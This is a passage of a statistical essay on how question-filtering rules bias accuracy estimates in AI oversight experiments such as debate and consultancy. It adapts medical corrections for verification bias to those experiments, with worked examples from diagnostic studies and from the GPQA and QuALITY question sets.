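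Most oversight experiments use both filters, so the net effect could go either way. Here is an invented pool of 1,000 answerable questions:

| Validators' answers | Questions | Aided overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree, non-experts right | 400 | 95% |
| Experts agree, non-experts wrong | 300 | 75% |
| Experts disagree, non-experts right | 100 | 70% |
| Experts disagree, non-experts wrong | 200 | 50% |

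Full-pool accuracy is 77.5%. The overseer would score 86% with the expert-agreement filter alone, 65% with the non-expert-failure filter alone, and 75% with both. The score with both filters is close to full-pool accuracy because two large errors happen to cancel. If the 75% in the second row were 80%, the filtered score would be slightly above full-pool accuracy (80% against 79%). Knowing which filters a researcher used is therefore not enough to tell whether the score is too high or too low.

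### When the ranking of two protocols changes

Researchers often care more about whether a protocol beats an alternative than about its exact score, and filtering is less likely to change the ranking than the score. If one protocol is better on the kept questions and at least as good on the dropped ones, it is better on the full pool, no matter how many questions the filter removed.

Filtering reverses the ranking of two protocols only if the one that trails on the kept questions leads by enough on the dropped ones. Suppose debate leads consultancy by 10 points on the kept set. Consultancy leads on the full pool if its lead on the dropped questions is more than 10 points times the ratio of kept to dropped questions. For QuALITY's own filter, that lead would have to be about 76 points, which is hardly believable. For Diamond, with 198 questions kept and 348 dropped, a lead of 6 points would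 be enough.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task, so it would stay ahead however the tasks were weighted. Several of the tasks use filtered datasets, so this doesn't settle what would happen on the questions those filters removed. The size of debate's advantage over unaided answering depends on the mix of tasks, especially on how many hide a text from the overseer. Kenton and colleagues also caution that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

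Their other comparison could easily reverse. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and a second debater argues against it. Kenton and colleagues found that overseers in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, overseers did a bit worse when the AI had chosen correctly but a lot better when it had chosen incorrectly. Which protocol is more accurate overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right, as these invented figures with the same pattern show:

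| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's accuracy when the AI chose the right answer | 90% | 85% |
| Overseer's accuracy when the AI chose the wrong answer | 10% | 40% |
| Overall, if the AI is right on 95% of questions | 86% | 83% |
| Overall, if the AI is right on 60% of questions | 58% | 67% |

With these figures, open debate is the better protocol whenever the AI answers fewer than about 86% of the questions correctly. A filter that keeps hard questions will usually lower the AI's own accuracy, so it could put open debate ahead on the kept set even if open consultancy is ahead on the full pool. The filtered result might still be the one to act on if the concern is tasks where the AI is often wrong.

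Rankings are especially unreliable if one of the systems being compared also did the filtering. Suppose two models each get 70% of a pool right, and a researcher keeps only the questions that the first model missed. If the researcher reuses its answers, the first model scores zero. Running it again removes the effect of chance errors, but the kept questions still concentrate on its weak spots, which the second model may not share. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions that test how AI models see images, used models to screen out questions that were too easy. It doesn't name the screening models and acknowledges that any effect on the rankings is unknown. An oversight experiment would have the same problem if it selected questions that a model got wrong unaided and then used that model as the overseer. The unaided score would be too low, so any protocol would seem to help.

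### The case for filtering

There are still good reasons to filter, and the strongest is that wrong answer keys make real differences between protocols look smaller. If a fraction *e* of the keys are wrong on questions with two options, a perfect overseer scores 1 − *e*, and an overseer's wrong answer is marked right whenever the key is also wrong. If overseers are as accurate on the questions with wrong keys as on the rest, the measured difference between two protocols is 1 − 2*e* times the true difference.

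In the NYU essay's worst case for GPQA's extended set, 26% of the answer keys would be wrong. A true difference of 10 points between protocols would then be measured as less than 5, and a researcher would need more than four times as many questions to detect it reliably. According to the essay, once a model passes 74% on the extended set, some of its further gains may come from matching wrong keys rather than from being better at science.

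Filtering seems to remove most of these errors but not all. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with annotated errors for research on oversight, new experts reviewed the Diamond questions. The researchers marked 7 of the 198 (3.5%) as unreliable because the new experts disagreed so strongly with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt about the answer. The true rate may be higher, because the new experts reviewed solutions based on the writers' own explanations, and it's easier to accept a plausible solution than to find the flaw in it. But even a somewhat higher rate would be far below 26%. At 3.5%, a true difference of 10 points would still measure about 9.

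A strict filter also discards sound questions. *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing systems that search documents, filters questions with a language model that looks for logical flaws, not with a panel of experts. When people checked 120 questions that had failed the filter, they found that 59 were sound. Of 120 that had passed, 12 were flawed. *RARE* argues that it is better to lose some valid questions than to keep flawed ones. That is reasonable for comparing systems on clean questions but a poor choice for estimating full-pool accuracy, because the sound questions that were rejected may differ from the ones that passed.

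Statistical efficiency is also part of the argument for a non-expert-failure filter. Questions that unaided people usually get right mostly dilute the measured effect, and an effect half as large takes about four times as many questions to detect.

These questions can, however, show whether a protocol does harm, because a persuasive adviser might talk people out of correct answers. In the earlier example, half of the pool was easy, everyone scored 90% on that half, and the protocol gained 36 points on the hard half and 18 overall. If the protocol also lowered accuracy on the easy half to 80%, the overall gain would be only 13 points, but an experiment on the hard half alone would still show a gain of 36.

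## The Begg–Greenes correction and its record in medicine

Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those whom doctors checked have the disease as often as those whom they didn't. This is a form of missing at random in which the decision to check depends only on the test result. If the assumption holds, an analyst can fill in the missing part of the table by applying the disease rate among checked patients to unchecked patients with the same result.

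### The correction step by step

The tutorial by Arifin and Yusof includes data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Doctors sent 471 of them for angiography, an invasive examination that shows whether an artery has narrowed by more than half.

| Scan result | Diseased | Not diseased | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
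| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Doctors verified 30% of the patients with a positive scan but only 3.5% of those with a negative one. Judging by the verified patients alone, the scan detects 195 of 200 diseased people, a sensitivity of 97.5%, and clears only 39 of 271 healthy ones, a specificity of 14.4%. The correction goes as follows:

1. Find the disease rate among verified patients for each scan result. It is 195 out of 427 (45.7%) after a positive scan and 5 out of 44 (11.4%) after a negative one.
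2. Apply each rate to everyone with that result. This gives about 650 diseased patients among the 1,423 positives and about 144 among the 1,265 negatives.
3. Subtract to get the healthy patients, about 773 with a positive scan and 1,121 with a negative one.
4. Recompute the two measures from the completed table. Sensitivity is 650 out of 794, or 81.9%, and specificity is 1,121 out of 1,894, or 59.2%.

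In symbols, with T+ and T− for the two scan results and D for disease:

sensitivity = P(T+) × P(D | T+, verified) ÷ [P(T+) × P(D | T+, verified) + P(T−) × P(D | T−, verified)]

This formula is Bayes' theorem with disease rates taken only from verified patients. The formula for specificity has the same form, with healthy patients in place of diseased ones and the negative result in the numerator.

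Most of the fall in sensitivity comes from five patients. Angiography found disease in 5 of the 44 verified patients with a negative scan, and the correction scales those 5 up to 144 because each verified negative stands for about 29 patients. With four such cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 85%, and with six it would be 79%. The 95% confidence interval therefore widens from 95–100% before the correction to 68–93% after it. The uncorrected interval is narrow only because its calculation assumes that the 200 diseased patients are a fair sample of everyone with the disease.

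### Predictive values and overall accuracy

The correction does not change either predictive value because, as in Alonzo's example, doctors who choose patients by scan result alone verify a representative sample of the patients with each result.

The rule about predictive values fails when doctors also consider something besides the test result. If they send older patients for angiography more often, the verified positives are older on average than the unverified ones, and their disease rate is probably different. When Arifin and Yusof account for whether each patient is 60 or over, the predictive values change slightly, from 45.7% to 44.4% for positive results and from 88.6% to 90.5% for negative ones.

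Oversight experiments mostly report accuracy, which is easy to write in terms of the predictive values:

accuracy = P(T+) × positive predictive value + P(T−) × negative predictive value

For the heart scan, 91% of the verified patients had a positive result, and positive results are right only 45.7% of the time, so accuracy among these patients is 49.7%. In the full group, 53% had a positive result, and accuracy rises to 65.9%. Both predictive values are the same in the two calculations, so the whole difference comes from the share of patients with positive results.

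The same formula works for an overseer who accepts or rejects a proposed answer:

full-pool accuracy = P(accept) × P(answer right | accepted, verified) + P(reject) × P(answer wrong | rejected, verified)

A question is verified when researchers have established whether its proposed answer is right. Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 questions, accepting 600 answers and rejecting 400. Researchers then check 50 of the acceptances, of which 45 were correct, and 200 of the rejections, of which 120 were correct. The overseer's accuracy is 66% on the checked questions, but 78% after weighting each group by its share of the full pool (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). This calculation requires the overseer's verdict on every question in the pool, which most filtered experiments lack.

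Accuracy is also easier to recover than sensitivity. By the usual formula for a weighted sum, the corrected accuracy of the heart scan has a standard error of about 2.6 points, compared with 6.4 for the corrected sensitivity. Because diseased patients are a minority, a few extra missed cases among patients who test negative change sensitivity much more than accuracy.

Correcting by verdict alone won't always help. In a debate between two answers, the analyst has to decide which one counts as the proposed answer. If the choice is random, acceptances and rejections will be about equally reliable, so changing their proportions makes little difference. The analyst would then need a covariate, an additional variable that separates reliable verdicts from unreliable ones, such as the overseer's stated confidence.

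### What the successors add

Begg and Greenes's method can handle categorical covariates. The analyst splits the patients into cells by test result and covariates such as sex and age group, applies the disease rate among each cell's verified patients to the whole cell, and adds up the cells. With many covariates, some cells contain hardly any verified patients. Alonzo and Pepe extended the method in 2005 by estimating each patient's chance of disease with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The extension can also use continuous variables such as exact age. If all the covariates are categorical and the model includes every interaction between them and the test result, the extension gives the same answer as the original method.

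Analysts can also avoid tiny cells by combining the covariates into a single propensity score, the estimated chance that a patient with those characteristics gets verified. They then group patients with similar scores and project disease rates within each group.

Inverse probability weighting uses the chance of verification more directly. Each verified patient is counted enough times to also represent similar patients who weren't verified. In the heart data, a verified positive counts 1,423/427 or about 3.3 times, and a verified negative counts 1,265/44 or about 29 times. The 195 and 5 diseased patients become 650 and 144, as before. The weights can be close to 1 if doctors verified nearly everyone. In an example from *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, doctors had verified 109 of 111 patients with a given combination of results, so 8 diseased patients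 become 8.146. If nobody of a given type was verified, there is no one to weight, and the method gives no estimate for that type.

When the test result is the only variable, weighting and Begg–Greenes are the same calculation. They differ once an analyst adds covariates, because Begg–Greenes then requires a good model of who has the disease, while weighting requires a good model of who gets verified. Weighting is therefore attractive when the verification rule is recorded but the causes of disease are poorly understood.

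Multiple imputation fills in the missing diagnoses. A model estimates each unverified patient's probability of disease, and the computer draws a diagnosis at random using that probability. It repeats this many times, computes sensitivity and specificity on each completed data set, and averages the results. The standard error includes the variation between data sets, to reflect uncertainty about the imputed diagnoses. The method's main advantage is that an analyst can calculate any statistic from the completed data without deriving a special formula. For the heart data, Arifin and Yusof created 85 completed data sets, following a rule of thumb that ties the number to the percentage of missing diagnoses.

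| Method, heart-scan data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% | 45.7% | 88.6% |
| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% | 45.7% | 88.6% |
| Begg–Greenes with age | 84.0% | 59.1% | 44.4% | 90.5% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Multiple imputation with age | 81.8% | 58.6% | 44.6% | 88.5% |

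The remaining successor is a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of disease with a model of verification. It is consistent, meaning that it settles on the right answer as the data grow, as long as at least one of the two models is right. For overall accuracy, it averages this quantity over all the cases:

*m* + (*v* / *π*) × (*c* − *m*)

Here *m* is the predicted chance that the verdict is correct, *π* is the estimated chance of verification, *v* is 1 for verified cases and 0 otherwise, and *c* is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 otherwise. The estimator starts with a prediction for every case, then uses the verified cases to measure and correct the error in those predictions.

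The same idea works for counting diseased patients. Suppose a bad disease model gives everyone with a negative heart scan a 20% chance of disease. It predicts 253 diseased patients among the 1,265 negatives. Among the 44 verified negatives it predicts 8.8, but angiography found 5, so the prediction is 3.8 too high. Each verified negative has a weight of about 29, so the estimator subtracts 109 from 253 and gets 144, the same number as Begg–Greenes. If instead the disease model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average out to zero among the verified patients, so the weights don't matter.

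The double protection covers only modelling mistakes. Both models use recorded information, so the estimator still assumes that the diagnoses are missing at random. If doctors relied on something they didn't write down, both models may be wrong. Arifin and Yusof also fit a model that allows verification to depend on the disease itself, and its sensitivity estimate on the same heart data is only 71%.

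### Simulations

A simulation can show how close a correction comes to the right answer, because that answer is known. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, generated 500 data sets for each of a dozen scenarios. Each data set had 200 or 1,000 simulated patients, of whom either 40% or 10% had the disease. Patients had an 80% chance of being verified after a positive result and a 40% chance after a negative one.

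An earlier simulation tested a resampling method from ecology, which draws patients from the verified group in proportion to their weights. The resulting data sets have about the right mix of patients, so an analyst can use ordinary methods. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, added two improved versions. One draws as many patients as there were in the full study, and the other also balances the numbers of diseased and healthy patients. The later simulation covers more scenarios, including tests that detect only 30% of cases, but it does not independently confirm the earlier one. It uses the same random seed and basic settings, and the results for the shared scenarios are identical.

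The table gives results for sensitivity in an easy and a hard scenario. Bias is the average error in percentage points, with the standard error in parentheses. True specificity is 60% in both scenarios.

| Method | 1,000 patients, 40% diseased, true sensitivity 60% | 200 patients, 10% diseased, true sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone verified | +0.2 (2.3) | −2.5 (6.2) |
| Verified patients only | +15.1 (2.6) | +1.0 (4.2) |
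| Begg–Greenes | +0.2 (3.1) | −6.3 (6.8) |
| Inverse probability weighting | +0.2 (3.1) | −6.3 (6.8) |
| Multiple imputation | +0.1 (3.2) | −10.0 (8.0) |
| Resampling, 2022 version | −0.1 (4.4) | −6.8 (13.3) |
| Resampling, full size | +0.4 (3.7) | −6.3 (10.8) |
| Resampling, balanced | +0.2 (3.8) | −6.3 (7.7) |

In the easy scenario, every correction removes nearly all of a 15-point error in sensitivity and an error of about −17 points in specificity. The corrected estimates are somewhat less precise than those from full verification, with the standard error for sensitivity rising from 2.3 points when everyone is verified to 3.1 with Begg–Greenes. The resampling methods are no more precise than Begg–Greenes in any scenario, so there is little reason to use them unless the analyst needs completed data for another purpose.

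The simulations don't report overall accuracy, but it can be calculated from their settings. With 40% of patients diseased and sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, accuracy among verified patients would be about 57% instead of 60%, because the errors in sensitivity and specificity mostly cancel. With 10% diseased, it would be about 46%. The error in an uncorrected accuracy figure can therefore be small or large under the same verification rule, depending on how common the disease is.

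Much of the corrections' apparent harm in the hard scenario comes from how the simulation handled data sets with an empty cell. Arifin and Yusof discarded them, including any with no verified patient whom the test had missed. With 200 patients, 10% of them diseased, and a test that misses a tenth of the cases, about 45% of data sets would have no verified missed case. Begg–Greenes would have estimated sensitivity at 100% in each of these. Adding them back would raise the average estimate from 84% to about 91%, close to the true 90%.

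That would fix the average, but the method still wouldn't be useful for a study of this size. A researcher has only one data set, and the estimate would be 100% if that data set contained no verified missed case and usually far lower if it contained one or two. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, showed this by changing the number of false negatives in a single simulated data set from 0 to 4. They measured performance by the area under the curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The corrected value ranged from 0.550, which would make the test nearly worthless, to 0.852, which would make it a good one.

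These simulations cannot show whether the missing-at-random assumption holds in a real study. Arifin and Yusof programmed their simulated doctors to verify 40% of patients with a negative result, whether or not those patients are ill. Real doctors might choose the 40% who look most ill. The results do show that the algebra works when the assumption is true, and how much data it needs.

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, describe a somewhat more realistic evaluation of the corrections by de Groot and colleagues. They took data from real patients with suspected blood clots, all of whom had a confirmed diagnosis, and deleted some of the diagnoses before applying the corrections. The relation between the diagnostic test and the disease was real, but the researchers still decided which diagnoses to delete.

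### Re-analyses of medical studies

Re-analyses of real studies show how much the correction can matter. Arifin and Yusof's 2022 and 2025 papers both re-analyse data on a liver scan for cancer and on diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Day and colleagues corrected the results of PROSTAGRAM, a prostate cancer screening study. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) examines a test in which a doctor draws cells from a breast lump with a thin needle. In the table, each arrow goes from the uncorrected figure to the Begg–Greenes figure, and the accuracy column is calculated from the published counts and rates.

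| Test | Verified | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scan | 471 of 2,688 | 97.5% → 81.9% | 14.4% → 59.2% | 50% → 66% |
| Liver scan | 344 of 650 | 89.5% → 83.6% | 62.8% → 73.8% | 83% → 81% |
| Diaphanography | 88 of 900 | 78.8% → 29.2% | 80.0% → 97.3% | 80% → 85% |
| Prostate MRI (PROSTAGRAM) | 166 of 403 | 87.5% → 87.9% | 50.7% → 78.9% | 54% → 79% |
| Breast cytology | 943 of 1,613 | 97.0% → 86.3% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 98% → 92% |

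The correction lowers sensitivity in four of the five studies and raises specificity in four, as the medical rule of thumb predicts. The rule doesn't extend to accuracy. In every study, doctors verified a smaller proportion of the negatives than of the positives, so the correction gives negative results more weight. This raises accuracy if negative results are more reliable than positive ones, as with the heart scan, and lowers it if they are less reliable, as with breast cytology.

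Diaphanography changes the most under correction. Doctors took biopsies from fewer than one patient in ten. The test seemed to detect 78.8% of cancers before correction, but the corrected analysis suggests it misses most of them. Its corrected sensitivity is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 13–45% from Begg–Greenes and 18–55% from weighting. Arifin and Yusof don't know why the intervals differ so much when the point estimates agree. Still, both intervals lie below 78.8%, so if diagnoses were missing at random, the uncorrected figure was far too high.

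In PROSTAGRAM, every man had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA blood test, and any positive result led to an invitation for biopsy. Day and colleagues extended Begg–Greenes to the eight possible combinations of results. The correction hardly changed the sensitivity estimates but sharply raised the specificity estimates for all three tests, from 49.3% to 78.0% for ultrasound and from 80.7% to 91.6% for PSA.

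The stable sensitivity depends on one man's biopsy. Of the 237 men without a biopsy, 17 had tested positive on at least one test but withdrew, and the other 220 had tested negative on all three. The correction needs a disease rate for those 220, which has to come from men with the same results who had a biopsy, and there was only one. He had the biopsy because a computer system flagged a lesion on his MRI scan, so he wasn't typical of the group. It found no significant cancer, and the method therefore assigned none to the 220. If it had found significant cancer, the method would have assigned it to all 220, and the estimated sensitivity of MRI would have dropped from 88% to about 7%.

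More moderate assumptions also make a large difference. Suppose 5% of the 220 men had significant cancer, about half the rate among the men who had a biopsy. That would add 11 cancers that all three tests missed and lower the sensitivity of MRI to about 54%. The published interval of 69–100% doesn't reflect this uncertainty. Analysts usually compute such intervals by resampling the men, which can't produce a cancer in a group whose only biopsy was clear.

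Day and colleagues prefer multiple imputation, partly because handling every combination of results becomes laborious. Their regression extrapolates from men with one or more positive tests to men with none, so it doesn't depend on that one biopsy in the same way. It assumes that the tests contribute independently to the odds of cancer. They found no significant interactions between the tests, but with only 16 cancers they would have had trouble detecting any. The two methods gave similar results, which they take as a sign that the methods support each other, but this is weak evidence because both methods assume that diagnoses are missing at random. Day and colleagues also recommend verifying a random sample of the people who test negative, which would have settled the question.

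The breast cytology study provides a rare way to check the projection. Doctors took tissue for histology, the most reliable diagnosis, mainly when the physical examination, imaging or cytology raised concern. Most of the other women had follow-up imaging over 18 months. El Chamieh and colleagues first pooled the histology and follow-up results and estimated sensitivity at 97%. They then treated histology as the only valid diagnosis and corrected for the women without it, which lowered the estimate to 86% with Begg–Greenes and 87% with multiple imputation.

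They also had to decide how to treat 154 results that the cytologist had called suspect, neither positive nor negative. The 97% sensitivity excludes these results. Counting them all against the test lowers sensitivity to 85% without any verification correction, so this choice matters about as much as the correction does. The same decision would arise in an oversight study if its overseers could answer "unsure".

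The Begg–Greenes correction lowered the estimate of sensitivity from 97% to 86% by adding missed cancers. Histology had found cancer in 24 of the 139 verified lumps with negative cytology, a rate of 17%. Applying that rate to the 632 unverified negatives adds 109 cancers. At the same rate, about 80 of the 472 unverified negatives with follow-up should have been cancers, but follow-up found one.

Follow-up imaging is less reliable than histology, and 18 months may be too short for a slow-growing tumor to show. But even if follow-up had missed half of the cancers, it would have found about 40. Using the follow-up results for the women who had them, and applying the same rate to those who dropped out, gives a sensitivity of about 97%. If follow-up caught only one cancer in ten, sensitivity would still be about 96%. The uncorrected figure seems to have been roughly right, and the correction made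 it worse by about 10 points.

The likely reason is that doctors didn't choose women for histology based on cytology alone. A woman with negative cytology who went on to histology usually had something else that worried her doctor, so the 139 verified lumps were much more likely to be cancer than the other 632. Begg–Greenes used only the cytology result, so it treated the two groups as equally likely to be cancer. The imputation model also included the imaging category, age and tumor size, yet its estimate was only about a point higher. Either the records didn't include what worried the doctors, or the model used them poorly.

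## Why the correction fails for most expert-agreement filters

In the breast cytology study, the correction probably failed because doctors chose women for histology partly for reasons missing from the records. This seems to be less of a problem for question filters. Researchers usually publish the filtering rule, and for QuALITY they also published validators' ratings, so an analyst can often work out why the filter dropped a particular question.

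That isn't enough to make the correction work. It needs four things:

- the overseer's verdict on every question in the pool, including the dropped ones
- data that are missing at random
- overlap, so that every type of question has some chance of passing the filter
- a definite right answer to each question

A fixed filtering rule guarantees that data are missing at random, but it also destroys overlap, because it removes every question on which the experts disagree. Researchers can supply the missing verdicts with some extra work, but a verdict requires a definite answer, and that is often what the expert validators couldn't agree on.

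### Verdicts on the dropped questions

Without verdicts on the dropped questions, an analyst could treat the overseer's correctness as the missing fact. That means sorting the whole pool into groups by whatever is on record, such as topic or length, and assuming that within each group the overseer would do equally well on kept and dropped questions:

full-pool accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share of the pool × accuracy on the group's kept questions)

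Suppose the pool is 60% biology and 40% physics, but the kept set is half biology and half physics. If the overseer scores 85% on the kept biology questions and 75% on the kept physics questions, the kept-set score is 80%, and the score adjusted to the pool's proportions is 81%. This is the Begg–Greenes calculation with groups of questions in place of test results.

Missing verdicts are also the easiest problem to fix, since anyone could run the same protocol on the dropped GPQA and QuALITY questions that are public, at the same cost per question. Deciding what to compare the new verdicts with is harder.

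### How a fixed rule destroys overlap

Suppose a filter keeps a question only if both of its expert validators match the answer key. Once the analyst knows how the two experts answered, nothing else affects whether the filter keeps the question, so missing at random holds automatically. But the groups look like this:

| Experts who matched the key | Chance of passing the filter | Overseer's accuracy on kept questions |
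|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | Measurable |
| One | 0% | No kept questions |
| Neither | 0% | No kept questions |

The Begg–Greenes correction uses the kept questions that one expert got wrong to estimate accuracy on all such questions. The filter keeps none of them, so the formula divides zero by zero. Inverse probability weighting has no such questions to weight, and the doubly robust estimator also divides by zero.

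Regression and multiple imputation will still produce a number, which makes the problem easier to overlook. Every kept question has the same level of expert agreement, so the kept set can't show how disagreement affects the overseer. The analyst has to leave agreement out and predict from topic, length and so on. The analyst can probably satisfy either overlap or missing at random, but not both. Leaving agreement out may preserve overlap, since most topics have some kept questions, but it makes missing at random doubtful, because within each topic the filter still separates the questions that experts agreed on from those they didn't.

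Medical statisticians are familiar with this problem. In PROSTAGRAM, Day and colleagues had only one biopsy to represent the men who tested negative on everything. When researchers apply an expert-agreement filter consistently, they don't have even one disputed question to represent those they excluded.

*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* uses the term "extreme verification bias" for studies in which nobody with a negative result gets the reference standard. In its invented example, 82 patients had both a CT scan and an MRI scan for lung cancer, and doctors took biopsies from everyone except the 21 who were negative on both. The biopsies confirmed 35 cancers, of which CT had found 26 and MRI 23. The sensitivity of CT could be anywhere from 46% to 74%, depending on how many of the 21 had cancer. But it is 1.13 times the sensitivity of MRI whatever that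 number is, because both scans missed every cancer among the 21.

Oversight researchers can't count on a similar comparison between two protocols, because the protocols might have given different verdicts on the dropped questions. Running both protocols on those questions could partly restore the comparison. Where the verdicts match, both protocols are right or both are wrong, so the difference in accuracy depends only on the questions where the verdicts differ.

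Arifin and Yusof mention a Bayesian method for studies that verify no negative results. It compensates for the missing data with outside information about how common the disease is. The equivalent for an oversight experiment would be an outside estimate of accuracy on disputed questions, which is the number the researcher was missing.

A looser filter helps a little because it lets researchers compare overseers on unanimous and slightly disputed questions. QuALITY's own rule, for example, can keep a training question when one of three untimed validators dissents. If overseers' accuracy were 85% when all three validators agreed and 75% when two did, a straight line would predict 65% when only one did. That would be a better guess than 85%, but the line has only two points, and questions that most careful readers get wrong may be a different kind of question. Khan et al. and Michael et al.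 required unanimity, so their question sets don't allow this comparison.

### Questions that non-experts solved

Non-expert-failure filters also break overlap, since a fixed rule never keeps a question that too many non-experts answered correctly. This hardly matters for these filters. If the experts agreed on the answer to a dropped question, the answer key is usually sound, and a researcher can show the question to an overseer and score the verdict.

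Suppose an overseer scores 80% on QuALITY's HARD questions and 92% on a random sample of 100 EASY ones. The two subsets are almost the same size, so accuracy on all 6,737 questions is about 86%. Sampling only 100 EASY questions gives a standard error of 2.7 points for that subset, which contributes about 1.4 points to the standard error of the overall accuracy. This calculation doesn't extrapolate from kept questions to dropped ones or assume anything about why non-experts succeeded.

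The correction requires sorting the dropped questions first. A non-expert counts as "right" if they matched the answer key, which means little if the experts disputed the key. Questions that fail both filters therefore belong with the disputed ones. The calculation also covers only the 6,737 questions that passed QuALITY's expert-agreement filter.

| What the correction needs | Dropped only because non-experts were right | Dropped because experts disagreed |
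|---|---|---|
| Overseer's verdicts | Researchers can collect them | Researchers can collect them |
| Missing at random | Unnecessary once the overseer has judged a random sample | Automatic if expert agreement is a covariate, doubtful otherwise |
| Overlap | Fails, but scoring the questions directly avoids the problem | Fails |
| Definite answer | Usually available | Often uncertain |

### Questions that experts disputed

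Experts can disagree because one of them made a mistake, the answer key is wrong, the question is badly worded, or nobody yet knows the answer. Most of these problems also make the question harder for an overseer. If a specialist misread a subtle question, an overseer with less knowledge might well misread it too. So it is unsafe to assume that the overseer would do as well on disputed questions as on agreed ones.

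The obvious remedy, collecting the overseer's verdicts and scoring them against the question writer's key, relies on a key that other experts confirmed for the kept questions but at least some experts rejected for the dropped ones. Medical researchers call this differential verification, meaning that some patients get the preferred reference standard and others get a substitute.

de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe how it affected a study of the elbow extension test, which doctors hoped could rule out a fracture. Patients who failed the test were to have an X-ray. Patients who passed were to get a phone call 7 to 10 days later, and came back for an X-ray only if they met certain criteria. The original analysis pooled the two kinds of follow-up. However, 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, contrary to the protocol.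 When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate accuracy against X-rays alone, the negative predictive value fell below the desired 97%.

Their estimate assumes that the 181 were a random sample of the patients who passed, but doctors may have chosen to X-ray the ones who worried them. If so, the true value against X-rays would be higher than the corrected one, much as in the breast cytology study.

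The substitute standard can be the better one. de Groot and colleagues compare two ways of confirming appendicitis: examining the removed appendix under a microscope and waiting to see whether the patient recovers. The microscope can reveal a few inflamed cells that would never have mattered, and a doctor deciding whether to operate might care more about recovery. Similarly, the writer of a specialist question may know the subject better than the validators who disputed it. But a researcher who pools results from the two standards can't tell what the accuracy figure measures.

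Errors in the writer's key can do a lot of damage. If a fraction *e* of the keys are wrong on two-option questions, and the errors are unrelated to the overseer's mistakes, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − *e*) + (1 − true accuracy) × *e*

An overseer who is right on 70% of the disputed questions would score 62% if 20% of the keys were wrong. Calculating true accuracy from the measured score requires knowing *e*, the share of keys that are wrong. A measured 62% corresponds to a true accuracy of 65% if *e* is 10%, 70% if it is 20%, and 80% if it is 30%. Wrong keys can also inflate the score. An overseer who shares the writer's misconception gets credit for it, and so does one whose debater has guessed which answer the writer intended.

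For studies that use two reference standards, de Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each. The equivalent here would be reporting accuracy on the kept questions alongside agreement with the writer on the disputed ones. They also cite a Bayesian method that adjusts for both standards being imperfect, but no such adjustment can give an answer to a question that has none.

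### Limits that need no assumptions

Without trustworthy scores for the dropped questions, a researcher can still calculate limits for full-pool accuracy by assuming that the overseer would miss all of them or get them all right. For an overseer who scores 80% on the kept set:

| Kept set | Share dropped | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, 6,737 of 7,620 | 12% | 71% | 82% |
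| GPQA main set, 448 of 546 | 18% | 66% | 84% |
| GPQA Diamond, 198 of 546 | 64% | 29% | 93% |

The gap between the limits equals the share of questions dropped. The limits for QuALITY's filter are narrow enough to be useful, but those for Diamond rule out very little. The table's limits assume that every dropped question is answerable, so the real range may be narrower, but not wider.

The Diamond range narrows considerably under the modest assumption that help doesn't lower the overseer's accuracy. If the questions have two options, the overseer should then score at least 50% on the dropped ones, which raises the lower limit from 29% to 61%. Someone who thinks persuasive debaters could talk overseers into wrong answers on disputed questions would reject this assumption, and an experiment on kept questions can't show whether that happens.

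### Zhou's ratios

Zhou's 1993 method lets an analyst check how strongly selection would have to depend on the truth to change the result. As Alonzo explains, the analyst supplies two ratios, one for patients with a positive test and one for patients with a negative test. Each ratio is the chance that doctors verify a diseased patient divided by the chance that they verify a healthy patient with the same result. For each test result, dividing the odds of disease among verified patients by the ratio gives the odds among all patients with that result.

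In the heart scan example from the previous section, with the ratio for positive scans held at 1, the corrected sensitivity would be about 90% instead of 82% if doctors were twice as likely to verify diseased patients as healthy ones after a negative scan. If they were half as likely, it would be 72%. The method reduces to Begg–Greenes only when both ratios equal 1. Alonzo writes that it does so whenever the two ratios are equal, but with both at 2, sensitivity would be about 85%.

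Accuracy needs only one ratio. Let *c* be how many times likelier the filter is to keep a question when the overseer is right on it than when the overseer is wrong. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of being right in the pool = odds of being right in the kept set ÷ *c*

A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If *c* is 2, the odds in the pool are 2 to 1 and full-pool accuracy is 67%. If *c* is 0.5, the odds are 8 to 1 and full-pool accuracy is 89%. The formula doesn't mention the share of questions dropped, but that share determines which values of *c* are possible and how extreme they are:

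| *c* | Full-pool accuracy | Accuracy on dropped questions, Diamond | Accuracy on dropped questions, main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 94% | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 83% | 85% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 69% | 39% |
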